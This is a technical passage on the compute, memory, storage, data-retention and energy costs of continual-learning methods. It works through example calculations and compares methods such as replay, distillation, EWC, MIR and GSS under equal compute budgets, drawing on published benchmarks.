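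The method handles 35,000 tweets a minute and 350,000 arrive, so the queue grows by 315,000 a minute and reaches about 454 million after a day. If each tweet takes up 1 KB with its label, that is 454 GB, which costs about $9 a month to store. Training on it would take nine more days, even if no new tweets arrived. Storing the queue is therefore affordable, but it doesn't help the method keep up.

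In practice the model skips data instead. A method ten times too slow trains on one batch in ten, and because posts must be labeled right away, an out-of-date model labels the rest. How much that hurts depends on how fast the stream changes. More hardware can also solve the problem. If a faster method would keep one server with eight H100s busy, the slow one would need ten, and the nine extra servers would cost about $3.3 million a year at the August rate. A fairer comparison would let the faster method spend the same money on more training.

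Compute can also limit learning when there is no queue. Prabhu and colleagues allowed 400 weight updates per stage, each on 1,500 images, for a total of 600,000 images. That was enough to train on 40% of the 1.5 million images stored by the fifth stage, but only 25% of the 2.4 million stored by the twentieth. Although they kept every image, the compute budget limited how many the model could train on, much as a cap on the buffer would.

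### When the data cannot stay

The arguments from cost assume that the old data exists and that the team may use it. Neither is certain.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organizations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for the purpose they collected it for. It also gives people the right to have their data erased in several situations, such as when they withdraw the consent the processing relied on. The organization must act without undue delay and normally has a month to respond. There are exceptions, including one for scientific research. Contracts can be stricter than the law, as when a hospital lends scans for a single project and requires their return afterwards.

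A retention rule limits the age of stored examples, not their number. Prabhu and colleagues add that the learning algorithm should not get to choose which private examples to delete. If images from the earlier stream of 16 per second must be deleted after 30 days, the team may hold about 41 million at any time, far more than most budgets would let it train on. The rule makes no difference if the model only needs the last month's data, but it leaves no examples to replay of a product or road sign that last appeared in the spring.

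The remaining options in that case are a penalty on changing weights, distillation on new inputs, or, if allowed, stored summaries such as average features per class. The first two barely helped with new classes on the digit test in the first section. A strict retention rule therefore lowers accuracy a lot when new categories are added, and probably much less when the categories stay the same.

Deletion requirements may also apply to the model, because its weights still hold information about deleted examples. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete those pictures and the face-recognition models it had built with users' photographs. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, authorities assess case by case whether a model trained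 on personal data is anonymous, and they may order a company to erase a model it trained unlawfully.

Each stored example needs a record of whose it is, when it arrived and what that person agreed to. Replay has an advantage here because deleting one example from a buffer is easy. A team that might also have to remove the example's influence from the weights should check now that it has the resources to retrain the model fully.

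Sometimes the old data was never stored. Video from one camera at 4 megabits per second comes to about 43 GB a day, or 1.3 TB a month. Holding a month of footage from 1,000 cameras would cost about $26,000 a month at Google's storage rate, before paying for the connections to upload it, so operators usually discard most of it. A team that decides on continual learning a year later then has no old footage to replay. Where the rules permit it, the team could keep a random 1% sample of the same footage for about 26 cents a month per camera, but it has to save the sample before it knows which footage it will need.

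### Slow disks and fixed working memory

Data can be legal to keep and cheap to store but still too slow to read. Replay draws old examples in random order, and a hard disk has to move its head for each one, so it manages perhaps 150 reads a second. Suppose a GPU can train on 2,000 photographs a second, each in its own 100 KB file. The disk delivers less than a tenth of that, leaving an expensive GPU idle most of the time. The same disk could supply about 200 MB a second, just enough, if it read the data in one continuous run. Engineers therefore shuffle the examples in advance and pack them into large files, or move the buffer to a solid-state drive or into RAM, though RAM is harder to justify after this year's price rises.

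Cloud storage providers charge for reading data as well as storing it. The worked examples in AWS's *Amazon S3* price list use a fee of $0.0004 per thousand reads. The largest run by Prabhu and colleagues, 8,000 updates on 1,500 images each, makes 12 million reads if each image is a separate object, which would cost about $4.80 on top of the $10 a month for storage. Moving data between two US regions costs 2 cents per GB, about as much as storing it for a month, so if the buffer is in a different region from the training machines, each full pass through it adds about a month's storage cost. The cheaper storage classes also suit replay poorly. Several add a fee for each retrieval and bill for a minimum of 30 to 180 days. Some count any object under 128 KB as 128 KB, which adds 28% to the cost of storing 100 KB photographs. These classes are better suited to an archive kept in case a team has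 to retrain from scratch.

Working memory differs from the other resources because a shortage stops the update altogether. The first section's example, a billion-weight model trained with Adam, needs 16 GB before any intermediate results. On an 8 GB device, that update fails at its first step, and more time doesn't help. Smaller batches reduce the intermediate results but not the 16 GB. The remaining options are to train fewer weights or use an optimizer that stores fewer values per weight. Nobody can add memory to a phone or sensor after it is sold, and on microcontrollers, the smallest chips, memory limits almost every other design choice.

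### Checking the limits in order

It saves work to check the limits that make an update impossible before those that only make it slower or more expensive. The table follows that order.

| Resource | What to work out | Sign that it is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | How long each kind of data may stay, and for what use | The model needs examples older than that |
| Working memory | Weights, gradient, optimizer records and intermediate results for the smallest usable batch | The total exceeds the free memory on the device |
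| Compute | The budget per batch, from measured training speed | One update needs more than the budget |
| Loading | Examples per second that the disk delivers in random order | The GPU could train faster than that |
| Storage | Arrival rate × size per example × time kept | The bill rivals the training bill, or the device is full |

Arockiaraj and colleagues build part of this check into DuoCL. For every batch, the method adds the features that the backbone extracts to running totals. Once every $K$ batches, it rebuilds a small classifier from those totals and adapts the backbone on $m$ examples that it kept from the previous $K$. It chooses

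$$m = \min\left(Kb,\ \left\lfloor \frac{K\,b\,F_{avail}}{s\,F_{slow}} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{M}{2} \right\rfloor\right)$$

The first term is the number of examples that arrived. The second is the number the compute budget allows, where $F_{slow}$ is the compute needed to train the backbone on one batch and $s$ is the number of gradient steps on the kept examples. The third is half the storage limit $M$, because the method holds two sets of examples at once.

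Suppose batches of 100 arrive, the backbone trains once every ten batches with one step, and training it on a batch takes four times the compute budget. With room for 2,000 examples, the three terms are 1,000, 250 and 1,000. Compute is the limit, so the method keeps 250 examples. Doubling the processor speed would raise $m$ to 500, but doubling the storage would not change it. With room for only 300 examples, the third term would fall to 150 and storage would be the limit. An engineer has to settle permission and working memory beforehand, because the formula does not include them.

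When the estimates for memory and compute are close, a small experiment helps. One run uses twice the buffer and the same number of updates, and the other uses the same buffer and twice the updates. The resource doubled in the more accurate run is likely the one worth increasing.

### Three systems and what limited them

Video analysis near the camera is a clear example of a compute limit. Bhardwaj, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Ekya*, studied edge servers, small machines close to the cameras that run compressed models on live footage. These models lose accuracy as the light, weather and crowds change, so the server regularly retrains them on recent video. Training and prediction share a GPU, so retraining leaves less compute for the live video and lowers accuracy until the better model is ready. Ekya runs short trial trainings on a small part of the data to estimate which cameras' models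 would gain most, and divides the GPU accordingly. In tests on recorded video from streets and cars, it was up to 29% more accurate than a simpler scheduler, which needed four times as much GPU capacity to match it. Ekya is a research system, so its results show what scheduling can do under realistic load but don't cover the problems of running a commercial service.

Google had plenty of processors for its phone keyboard, Gboard, but its servers were not allowed to use most of the text people typed. Hard, Rao and colleagues therefore trained Gboard's next-word prediction model on the phones themselves (*Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction*, 2018). Each phone trained on its own text and sent back only a change to the weights, and a server averaged the changes. A phone could take part only when it was charging, idle and on an unmetered network. Training took four to five days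 and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones. Because this was a single model trained over a few days, it provides little evidence about forgetting, but it shows how a limit on permission to use data becomes a limit on time, since the phones are available only for part of the day.

Advertising systems collect far more data than they can train on. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that combined decision trees with a simple classifier and learned from each day's clicks. Training daily instead of weekly reduced the prediction error by about 1%. Training on a random tenth of the data reduced accuracy by only about 1%, so sampling could save most of the training time. The memory bottleneck was storing ads that had not yet been labeled. The system has to wait a while for a click before it can label an ad "not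 clicked", and it has to keep every ad shown in the meantime in memory. A longer wait gives more accurate labels, but uses more memory and makes the training data older.

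## Counting what each method costs

To check whether a method fits within the compute budget, an engineer can estimate how much compute it needs before running it. The most convenient unit is one forward pass of the network over one arriving batch.

A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the forward pass does that multiplication once. The backward pass does two multiplications of the same size, one to get the gradient for the layer's weights and one to carry the gradient back to the previous layer. Training on a batch therefore takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and a replay update on one new batch and one stored batch takes about as much as six.

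The rule of three applies when every layer trains. If only the final classifier trains, there is almost no backward pass and a batch takes one unit of compute. Prabhu and colleagues therefore allowed classifier-only training three times as many updates as full training.

### A formula for the cost of an update

One formula covers most methods that learn from a stream:

$$N = s\,(1+j)(3+e) + q$$

$N$ is the number of forward passes per arriving batch, $s$ is the number of weight updates the method makes on that batch, and $j$ is the number of stored batches it replays in each update. $e$ is the number of extra passes per example in an update, and $q$ is the work done once per arriving batch, usually to choose stored examples. Simple replay has $s = j = 1$ and $e = q = 0$, so $N = 6$.

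Ghunaim and colleagues measured the FLOPs that several methods need to train on 1,000 images and divided them by the FLOPs for simple replay. They checked the results with a formula that counts passes, which gives the same ratios.

| Method | Extra passes per example ($e$) | Passes for selection ($q$) | Total ($N$) | Ratio to replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Distillation (LwF) with replay | 1 | 0 | 8 | 4/3 |
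| RWalk | 3 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| MIR | 0 | 9 | 15 | 2.5 |
| PoLRS | 6 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| GSS | 0 | 33 | 39 | 6.5 |

LwF runs the old network forward on every example to get its targets. RWalk penalizes changes to important weights and keeps re-estimating their importance during training. Its ratio of 2 is consistent with adding a second forward and backward pass. PoLRS trains three copies of the model to find a good learning rate.

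MIR and GSS use their extra computation to choose examples. MIR makes a trial update on the new batch, then replays the stored examples whose loss the trial would raise most. The trial takes three units, and scoring three batches of candidates before and after the trial would account for the other six. GSS keeps the buffer varied by running forward and backward passes on ten extra batches of stored images, which takes 30 units. One more forward and backward pass on the new batch would account for the remaining three. Ghunaim and colleagues rounded GSS's ratio down to 6 for their experiments.

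The split between $e$ and $q$ matters when a method makes several updates per batch. With two updates, LwF, RWalk and PoLRS use twice as much compute as with one. MIR chooses its examples only once per batch, so its compute rises from 2.5 to just 3.5 times that of a single replay update. That is 1.75 times the compute of replay with two updates.

Some methods need more compute per update as the number of tasks grows. GEM, the slow method in the timing test described earlier, computes a separate gradient on stored examples from every past task before each update. If each set of stored examples is as large as the new batch, an update during the twentieth task takes 60 units of compute, ten times as much as simple replay, not counting the compute for GEM's optimization problem.

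EWC is among the methods that need the least compute. It estimates the importance of the weights once per task, which takes only 600 single-image passes for 200 images. The penalty takes a few operations per weight, or about 0.1 billion FLOPs for the 25.6 million weights of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Training that network on a batch of 128 photographs takes over 3,000 billion FLOPs. An EWC update without replay therefore takes three units, half as many as replay.

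### Two prices for distillation

Prabhu and colleagues count distillation as 1.5 times the compute of ordinary training, while Ghunaim and colleagues count it as 4/3 times. Both teams agree that a forward pass takes half as much compute as a backward pass. Training on a batch takes one of each, so the old network's extra forward pass adds a third, which gives 4/3.

Prabhu and colleagues counted distillation's extra forward pass as half of a training update. They therefore gave distillation methods 267 updates for every 400 that simple replay received, when the correct number would have been 300. In the same appendix, they count a forward pass as a third of an update when they calculate the compute needed to select examples. By that count, a method that scores three times as many candidates as it trains on uses twice as much compute as random selection.

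*No Forgetting Learning* (Vahedifar and Zhang, 2025) gives separate evidence for the lower estimate of distillation's computation. In complete training runs without replay on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, LwF needed 1.30 times as much computation as SI, a penalty method similar to EWC. Prabhu and colleagues' comparison put distillation at a disadvantage by overestimating its computation, but 33 extra updates on top of 267 would probably not have changed much.

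Running the old network once on each new image and saving its outputs avoids most of the extra compute. Over 100 passes through the data, each image then takes 301 units of compute instead of 400. This works only if the images stay the same, and most training recipes randomly crop or flip them on each pass. In the last of ten ImageNet stages, saving outputs for 900 old classes on each of about 128,000 new images takes 461 MB in total, at four bytes per number. That is ten times the size of ResNet-18, the smaller network that many of these tests use, though the outputs can stay on disk.

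### The compute ratio and skipped batches

To find out whether a method keeps up, multiply $N$ by the FLOPs of one forward pass. The result is the compute the method requires per batch, $F_{req}$. Arockiaraj and colleagues divide it by the compute budget to get the compute ratio, and from that they get the average number of batches that the method skips for each one it trains on:

$$\rho = \frac{F_{req}}{F_{avail}} \qquad\qquad S = \max(0,\ \rho - 1)$$

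Suppose a ResNet-50 learns from 64 images a second in batches of 128, so a batch arrives every two seconds. If the device can perform $10^{12}$ FLOPs per second for training, the budget is $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs per batch. One forward pass over 128 images takes about $1.046 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs, and replay needs six times that, or $6.28 \times 10^{12}$. The compute ratio is therefore 3.14, and the method skips about two batches per update. The table applies the same calculation to other methods.

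| Method | Forward passes per batch | Compute ratio | Batches skipped per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only, no replay | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New data only, or EWC | 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Simple replay | 6 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Distillation with replay | 8 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| RWalk | 12 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| MIR | 15 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| PoLRS | 18 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| GSS | 39 | 20.4 | 19.4 |

Even without replay, training on this device can't keep up, because the compute budget is enough to train on about 82 images every two seconds, while 128 arrive. A device ten times faster would lower replay's compute ratio to 0.31 and allow three replay updates per batch.

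A method's published ratio to replay equals its compute ratio only when replay exactly keeps pace with the stream, as Ghunaim and colleagues assumed in their main test. When they doubled the stream's speed, every compute ratio doubled. Arockiaraj and colleagues set budgets equal to one, two and three forward passes per batch, which gave replay compute ratios of 6, 3 and 2. The part of their method that learns from every batch had a ratio of about 0.01 even on the smallest budget, because it reuses features the network has already computed for its predictions.

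People often confuse two ways of counting operations. Many sources list ResNet-50 at about 4 billion operations per image, but they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Counting them separately gives about 8 billion FLOPs, the figure used to calculate the 1,046 billion above. With the smaller number, replay would seem to need 1.6 times the budget instead of 3.1. Vahedifar and Zhang report these combined operations in a column labeled "FLOPs". Their ratios between methods are valid, but their absolute numbers are not comparable with those of Arockiaraj and colleagues.

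### What the pass count leaves out

FLOPs predict training time poorly when methods also do work other than floating-point arithmetic. In Vahedifar and Zhang's tests on ImageNet, iCaRL and DER++, a version of Dark Experience Replay, needed nearly the same computation, but DER++ finished in 21 hours and iCaRL took 64. iCaRL was probably slower because it selects images for the buffer one at a time and has other steps that keep the GPU waiting. A short timed run would reveal these delays, which the formula leaves out.

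The number of epochs (full passes through the data) is an even weaker measure. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes an add-on for existing methods that trains briefly on the new task, then goes back to the old model and trains for the remaining epochs using knowledge from both versions. The total number of epochs stays the same, but memory use roughly doubles, and computation also rises if the second phase runs an additional frozen network on each example.

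Methods can also increase the computation needed for each prediction. Prompt-based methods such as L2P run the network once to choose the prompts and again to classify the image. EASE, which trains an adapter for each task, passes each image through several adapters. If a stage has 5,000 new images and the model trains on them for ten epochs, training takes as much computation as 150,000 single-image passes. A service that classifies 64 images a second uses that much extra computation in 39 minutes if each image needs one extra pass, or in just over four minutes if each needs nine.

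### Counting bytes

The count should include the size of each item a method stores and where it is kept. A buffer can stay in storage, but anything used in every update must be in or near working memory. The table gives sizes for ResNet-18 at four bytes per weight and for a language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes per weight.

| Item | Copies of the model | ResNet-18 | 70 billion weights |
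|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 1 | 44.7 MB | 140 GB |
| Gradient | 1 | 44.7 MB | 140 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 2 | 89.4 MB | 280 GB |
| Old network for distillation | 1 | 44.7 MB | 140 GB |
| EWC's old weights and importance values | 2 | 89.4 MB | 280 GB |
| Eight full networks, one per task | 8 | 358 MB | 1,120 GB |

For small image classifiers, the stored images take up far more space than any of these. For example, 20,000 uncompressed ImageNet photographs take up about 3 GB, or 67 times as much as ResNet-18.

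Published memory figures often leave out some of what a method stores. Vahedifar and Zhang list EWC at 44.7 MB, which is the size of ResNet-18 alone and excludes the saved copy of the old weights and the importance values. *CLoG* (2024), a benchmark for image generators, counts three copies of the model for EWC and SI, and two for methods that store only an old network. By that count, EWC on ResNet-18 takes 134 MB.

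EWC's records grow with each task if the engineer keeps a separate set for each one. Merging the sets into one running total keeps the size constant, and Vahedifar and Zhang do this in a version of their method that trains LoRA adapters. However, they found that after more than 20 tasks the merged importance values no longer matched the current ones well.

Networks that grow use more compute and memory in both training and prediction. Progressive networks add a full network for each task, while MEMO shares the early layers and copies only the later ones. Vahedifar and Zhang still measured 8.5 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph for MEMO, compared with 2.5 for a network of fixed size. MEMO's peak GPU memory during training was 10.6 GB, compared with 4.4 GB for SI.

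SI's 4.4 GB is about a hundred times the size of ResNet-18. Most of a small network's working memory goes to the intermediate results for the batch, so halving the batch saves far more than removing EWC's records. In a very large language model, the weights and their copies take up a much larger share of memory.

Gradient projection protects old tasks by storing, for each layer, a basis of the input directions those tasks rely on. It then removes from every update the part that would change the layer's response along those directions. If the layer takes in $d$ numbers and the method keeps $k$ directions, the basis has $d \times k$ entries. A square layer has $d^2$ weights, so the basis adds a fraction $k/d$ of the layer's size. Keeping 1,024 of 8,192 directions would add an eighth, or about 17.5 GB at two bytes per entry for a 70-billion-weight model made of such layers. At $k = d$, the basis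 is as large as the layer, and no direction is left for learning anything new.

Projection needs more memory in image networks because a convolution layer with 3 × 3 filters takes in nine numbers per input channel. If the layer has equal numbers of input and output channels, a full basis is nine times the size of its weights. The computation is modest in both cases. For a square layer in a language model, projecting the gradient takes about as much computation as a forward pass over $2k$ tokens (word pieces), and large training batches contain many more.

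### The same count for 70 billion weights

An ordinary Adam update of the 70-billion-weight model needs 140 GB for the weights, 140 GB for the gradient and 280 GB for the running averages, or 560 GB in total. Eight 80 GB A100s have 640 GB, which leaves 80 GB for intermediate results. Distillation raises the total to 700 GB, and EWC raises it to 840 GB, which takes at least eleven of these GPUs. Many training programs keep Adam's averages at four bytes per number for accuracy, which adds 280 GB.

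Storing the records is cheap by comparison. At 2 cents per GB per month, EWC's extra 280 GB costs $5.60 a month on disk. The same space would hold about 70 billion tokens of English text, at roughly four bytes each. Text can stay on disk until an update uses it, but EWC uses all of its records in every update.

Eight full copies of the model, one for each customer or task, cost about $22 a month to store. Keeping all eight ready to answer requests takes 1,120 GB of GPU memory, or at least fourteen 80 GB GPUs instead of the two needed for one copy. Loading a copy only when a request needs it saves GPUs but makes the user wait while 140 GB moves from disk. Adapters avoid most of this memory use and delay because the customers can share one copy of the main model.

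### One score for the whole cost

Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023), in *How Efficient Are Today’s Continual Learning Algorithms?*, combined accuracy and three costs into a single number called NetScore:

$$\Omega = 20 \log \frac{a^2}{p^{0.125}\, u^{0.125}\, m^{0.125}}$$

Here $a$ is the final accuracy in percent, $p$ is the number of weights, $u$ is the number of training updates, counting one image per update, and $m$ is the total memory and storage. Using the natural logarithm and $m$ in bytes reproduces the published scores. The researchers compared methods that use ResNet-18 to learn ImageNet's 1,000 classes in ten stages, and counted resource use only after the first stage. Accuracy is top-5, the percentage of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The table gives most of their results.

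| Method | Weights (millions) | Top-5 accuracy (%) | Memory and storage (GB) | Updates (millions) | NetScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full training run | 11.7 | 89.1 | 192.9 | 115.3 | 27.5 |
| iCaRL | 11.7 | 44.0 | 22.3 | 79.9 | 5.6 |
| BiC | 11.7 | 73.2 | 22.3 | 119.9 | 25.0 |
| WA | 11.7 | 81.1 | 22.3 | 133.2 | 28.8 |
| DER (one network per stage) | 116.9 | 82.9 | 22.7 | 213.2 | 22.7 |
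| REMIND (replays compressed features) | 11.7 | 79.4 | 2.1 | 58.8 | 36.0 |

The reported replay budget for most of these methods is 20,000 images, or 3 GB, but they use more than seven times that during training because they also store all the new images for a stage, about 128,000. REMIND avoids this because it learns from new images as they arrive.

BiC, WA and DER each use more updates than one full training run on all the data. Harun and colleagues present this as a failure of methods meant to save computation. The comparison is fair if the team needs a model only at the end. If it needs an up-to-date model after every stage, retraining nine times on a growing dataset would take about 623 million updates at the same number of epochs, three times as many as DER needs.

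Counting updates leaves out the compute that distillation methods use to run the old network. If iCaRL runs its old network alongside every update, each update takes four units of compute instead of three, and the saving over one full training run shrinks from 31% to 8%.

NetScore also fixes a trade-off between accuracy and resources. Harun and colleagues chose the exponent of 0.125 to keep scores from going negative, not to reflect prices. With these exponents, halving any one of the three resource measures raises the score as much as improving accuracy from 80% to 83.5%. A hospital would weigh accuracy against resources differently from a photo app. Teams that know their prices can instead express compute, storage and GPU rental in dollars and set a minimum accuracy.

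### Measuring energy

Measured energy includes work that FLOPs miss, such as moving data. Trinci, Magistri and colleagues (2024), in *How green is continual learning, really?*, adapted the pretrained image model ViT-B/16 to new classes on three datasets with replay, prompt-based and feature-based methods. They compared the energy use with that of training only on new data and of full retraining at each stage. For their Energy NetScore, they replaced the separate costs with one measured quantity, $E$, the energy in kilowatt-hours:

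$$\Omega = 20 \log \frac{A^{\alpha}}{E^{\beta}}$$

$A$ is accuracy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight accuracy and energy. The score still depends on the chosen weights, but its energy term is a physical measurement. Trinci and colleagues read the power use of the processor and GPU from the hardware and estimated that of the RAM from the amount in use. During training, the GPU accounted for about 79% of the energy, the processor for 15% and the RAM for 6%, regardless of method or dataset. The hardware readings cover everything running on the device, so they are reliable only when no other job shares it.

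Trinci and colleagues found that types of method differ widely in the energy they use for both training and prediction, and they consider prediction energy crucial for judging environmental impact. They know of only one earlier energy study of continual learning, in which Chavan and colleagues (2023) measured four methods in an industrial setting. That study recommended alternating continual learning with full retraining when performance reaches a set limit. Full retraining uses much more energy than an update, so a fair estimate spreads the energy of each full run over all the updates between two retrainings.

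For a team that rents GPUs, electricity is a small part of the bill. The CLEAR training run from the previous section takes about 33 hours on one A100. If the GPU draws its full 400 watts and accounts for 79% of the total energy, the run uses about 17 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $1.70 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the GPU for the run costs about $100 at the 2023 price of $3 an hour, or about $49 at the lower reserved rate from August 2026. On a battery-powered device, though, energy can limit how often the model updates.

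## Comparing methods at equal compute

A method can beat plain replay just by using more compute. To find out whether the method itself is better, researchers have to give both the same compute, usually by letting replay make extra updates.

### How to run the comparison

The researcher first fixes a compute budget for each time step, the interval between one arrival of data and the next. The budget can be a number of weight updates if every method uses the same network, image size and batch size. Otherwise, it has to be in FLOPs. Prabhu and colleagues counted updates in their 2023 benchmark so that hardware and code quality would not affect the results.

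Every method then pays for its own overhead out of that budget. Counting one forward pass over a batch as one unit, a method can make

$$U = \frac{B - q}{c}$$

updates per time step, where $B$ is the budget, $q$ is any work the method does once per time step, and $c$ is the compute that one update takes. The table applies this to a budget of 1,200 units, with $q = 0$.

| What happens in each update | Units per update | Updates allowed |
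|---|---|---|
| The whole network trains on a batch | 3 | 400 |
| The old network also runs, for distillation | 4 | 300 |
| The network scores three batches and trains on the best third | 6 | 200 |
| Only the last layer trains | 1 | 1,200 |

Prabhu and colleagues used these numbers for ImageNet photographs, except that their overestimate of distillation's cost left it with 267 updates.

Comparing methods on a live stream requires a different rule, because data keeps arriving while a slow method trains. Ghunaim and colleagues made each method skip training on the number of batches implied by its compute ratio, but still scored it on every image.

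That rule suits an engineer whose hardware is fixed. For engineers who can buy more, Ghunaim and colleagues ran a second version with a slower stream. In this version, no method misses data, and replay makes extra updates until it uses as much compute as the method it is compared with.

Extra updates don't always help replay, though. In a small test on CIFAR-100 with a buffer of 100 images, replay reached 18.45% accuracy with three times its usual compute and 17.09% with six times, probably because the network kept training on the same few images. A fair baseline in that case needs a larger buffer or fewer updates.

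All methods should also have the same storage in bytes, and researchers should choose the learning rate and other settings on data outside the scored stream. Ghunaim and colleagues tuned on the first 5% of their stream and scored on the rest, but they tuned every method as if it could keep up with the stream. A method that trains on only one batch in six might do better with a higher learning rate, so their main test may slightly underestimate how well the slow methods perform.

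It also helps to include baselines that need very little compute, such as a simple classifier on a frozen network or a rule that repeats recent labels without using the image. A compute-heavy method that loses to one of these is probably not worth tuning further.

### Results when all the data stays in storage

Prabhu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their experiments took more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Their first dataset, ImageNet2K, adds 1,000 new classes to the original 1,000. The 1.2 million original photographs are stored from the start, and another 1.2 million arrive over 20 time steps, either shuffled or one group of classes at a time. Their second dataset has 580,000 landmark photographs in 10,788 classes, and the photographs arrive in timestamp order.

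Each step allowed 400 updates on ImageNet2K and 100 on the landmarks dataset, with 1,500 images per update. All images stayed in storage, but by step 20 the ImageNet2K budget covered only a quarter of them. The landmarks budget covered about one full pass through the stored images at step 5 and 0.26 of a pass at step 20.

Drawing landmark images uniformly at random gives old images far more training than new ones. By the end of the stream, the model will have trained on an image from the first step about 19 times, but it has only about a one-in-four chance of ever training on an image from the last step. Prabhu and colleagues therefore tested ways of drawing recent images more often. They added these, and several other techniques from published methods, to plain replay one at a time.

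Low-compute rules for picking training images, such as drawing equally from every class or favoring recent images, performed about the same as uniform sampling. Drawing equally from every class did slightly better, by about 2.5 points on the shuffled ImageNet2K stream, so it became the default for the remaining tests. Training only on the newest images made the network forget the original ImageNet classes. Methods that first ran the network on extra candidates to find the most useful ones did clearly worse than uniform sampling, because the extra computation halved the number of updates they could make.

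The table compares plain replay with a distillation method that penalizes the squared difference between old and new outputs, one of the best of the four tested. Accuracy is in percent, measured on separate test images and averaged over all time steps.

| Stream | Plain replay | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet2K, shuffled | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet2K, new classes in groups | 64.9 | 64.0 |
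| Landmarks | 35.7 | 26.4 |

The one-point gaps on ImageNet2K are small enough that the missing 33 updates could account for part of them. The nine-point gap on the landmarks is much too large for the missing updates to explain. Prabhu and colleagues attribute it to the small budget, and their next experiment supports this. On the landmarks, distillation finished 11.41 points behind replay with 40 updates per step and 3.85 points behind with 400. It still did not overtake replay at 800 or 1,200 updates.

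Distillation also had little opportunity to help in these tests, because it is mainly meant to preserve old knowledge when the old data is missing, and here the old images and their correct labels were always available.

When a network trains mostly on new classes, its last layer tends to favor them, and many methods try to correct this. CosineFC and ACE, which change how the last layer learns, sometimes led in the first few steps before plain replay caught up. BiC and WA adjust the layer after training. BiC was somewhat competitive, and WA did badly. Drawing training images equally from every class probably removes much of the bias that these methods correct. The test of ACE was also weak because Prabhu and colleagues treated all stored images as new, which makes ACE's loss almost the same as the ordinary loss.

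Training only the last layer was the one way of saving compute that looked promising, but its results depended on the pretrained network. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, it scored 23.73 points lower on the landmarks than training the whole network, despite three times as many updates. With a stronger network, pretrained on about a billion Instagram images and then on ImageNet, the gap fell to 9.45 points. Training only the last layer of the stronger network also beat full training of the weaker one by 8.08 points on average. A team short of compute may therefore gain more from a better pretrained network than from a better update method.

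The ranking did not change when Prabhu and colleagues divided the landmark stream into 50 or 200 steps with the same total compute. It also held when they used smaller batches and proportionally more updates.

"Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning: What Does Matter?" (Prabhu et al., 2023) concludes that traditional continual learning methods fail "with no exception" to beat plain replay under a compute limit. The paper reviews 22 published systems and marks 12 as unable to scale to large datasets or to work outside the class-incremental setting. It then tests individual components from these systems, not whole systems. Its conclusion is therefore a little too broad, because the experiments don't rule out a combination that works better than its parts.

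Replay also did worse than a stronger reference, a network trained in one go on all the data so far with the whole budget up to that point. By step 20 of ImageNet2K, that budget was 8,000 updates, or five passes over all 2.4 million images. The reference is a fair target for the final model, but repeating this training at every step to stay up to date would take 84,000 updates, compared with 8,000 for replay.

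### Results when the stream does not wait

Ghunaim and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a stream of 39 million Flickr photographs, in time order, to predict which of 712 regions each was taken in. Every update used 128 new images and 128 from a buffer of 40,000. They set the stream's speed so that plain replay could just keep up. The table gives online accuracy, in percent, at the end of this fast stream.

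| Method | Compute relative to replay | Online accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | 20.27 |
| ACE | 1 | 19.42 |
| LwF | 1.33 | 18.69 |
| RWalk | 2 | 16.07 |
| PoLRS | 3 | 13.59 |
| MIR | 2.5 | 11.89 |
| GSS | 6 | 9.10 |

Accuracy falls almost consistently as methods require more compute. On a stream this long, replay makes nearly 290,000 updates and GSS fewer than 50,000. When Ghunaim and colleagues doubled the stream's speed, so that even replay missed half the batches, replay was still the most accurate method.

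The slow methods could have done worse than replay because they trained on fewer images or because they learned less from the images they had. To separate the two causes, Ghunaim and colleagues made replay skip the same batches as each competitor and spend the spare time on extra updates. This slowed version did worse than replay at full speed but still beat every competitor, including GSS by up to 3.5 points. Skipping batches therefore explains much of GSS's 11-point deficit, but not all of it.

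On the slow stream, no method missed any data. RWalk now beat replay when replay made only one update per batch, and an ordinary comparison would have reported that result. When replay received as much compute as RWalk, it again beat RWalk by a wide margin. Replay with matched compute also beat PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17. Its accuracy reached up to 35%, compared with 20% for replay with one update.

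Ghunaim and colleagues also gave every method a second update per batch, which adds relatively little to the compute MIR and GSS need. Replay's lead over GSS narrowed from 17 to 14 points and its lead over MIR from 11 to 10. LwF was closest to replay, which fits its low compute overhead.

The tuning runs on the first 5% of the stream gave a similar result. With no missed data, one update per batch and the best learning rate, replay reached 10.9%, LwF 11.1%, RWalk 11.0%, and MIR and PoLRS 10.8% each. So the methods that use more compute gained almost nothing over replay, even when Ghunaim and colleagues did not penalize them for it.

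A few methods beat replay, but only by small margins. ACE beat it by 1.45 points on the shuffled CIFAR-10 stream and 0.80 points on the shuffled CIFAR-100 stream. On the slow CIFAR-100 stream, LwF and MIR each beat replay with matched compute by about 0.35 points. ACE was also very slightly ahead on the large stream when the network started without pretraining.

### Credit for guessing from recent labels

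Hammoud and colleagues' blind classifier also did well on the Flickr stream. By always predicting the most common of the last ten labels, it scored 17%, compared with 2% for random guessing. Four of the seven methods in the table above scored below 17%.

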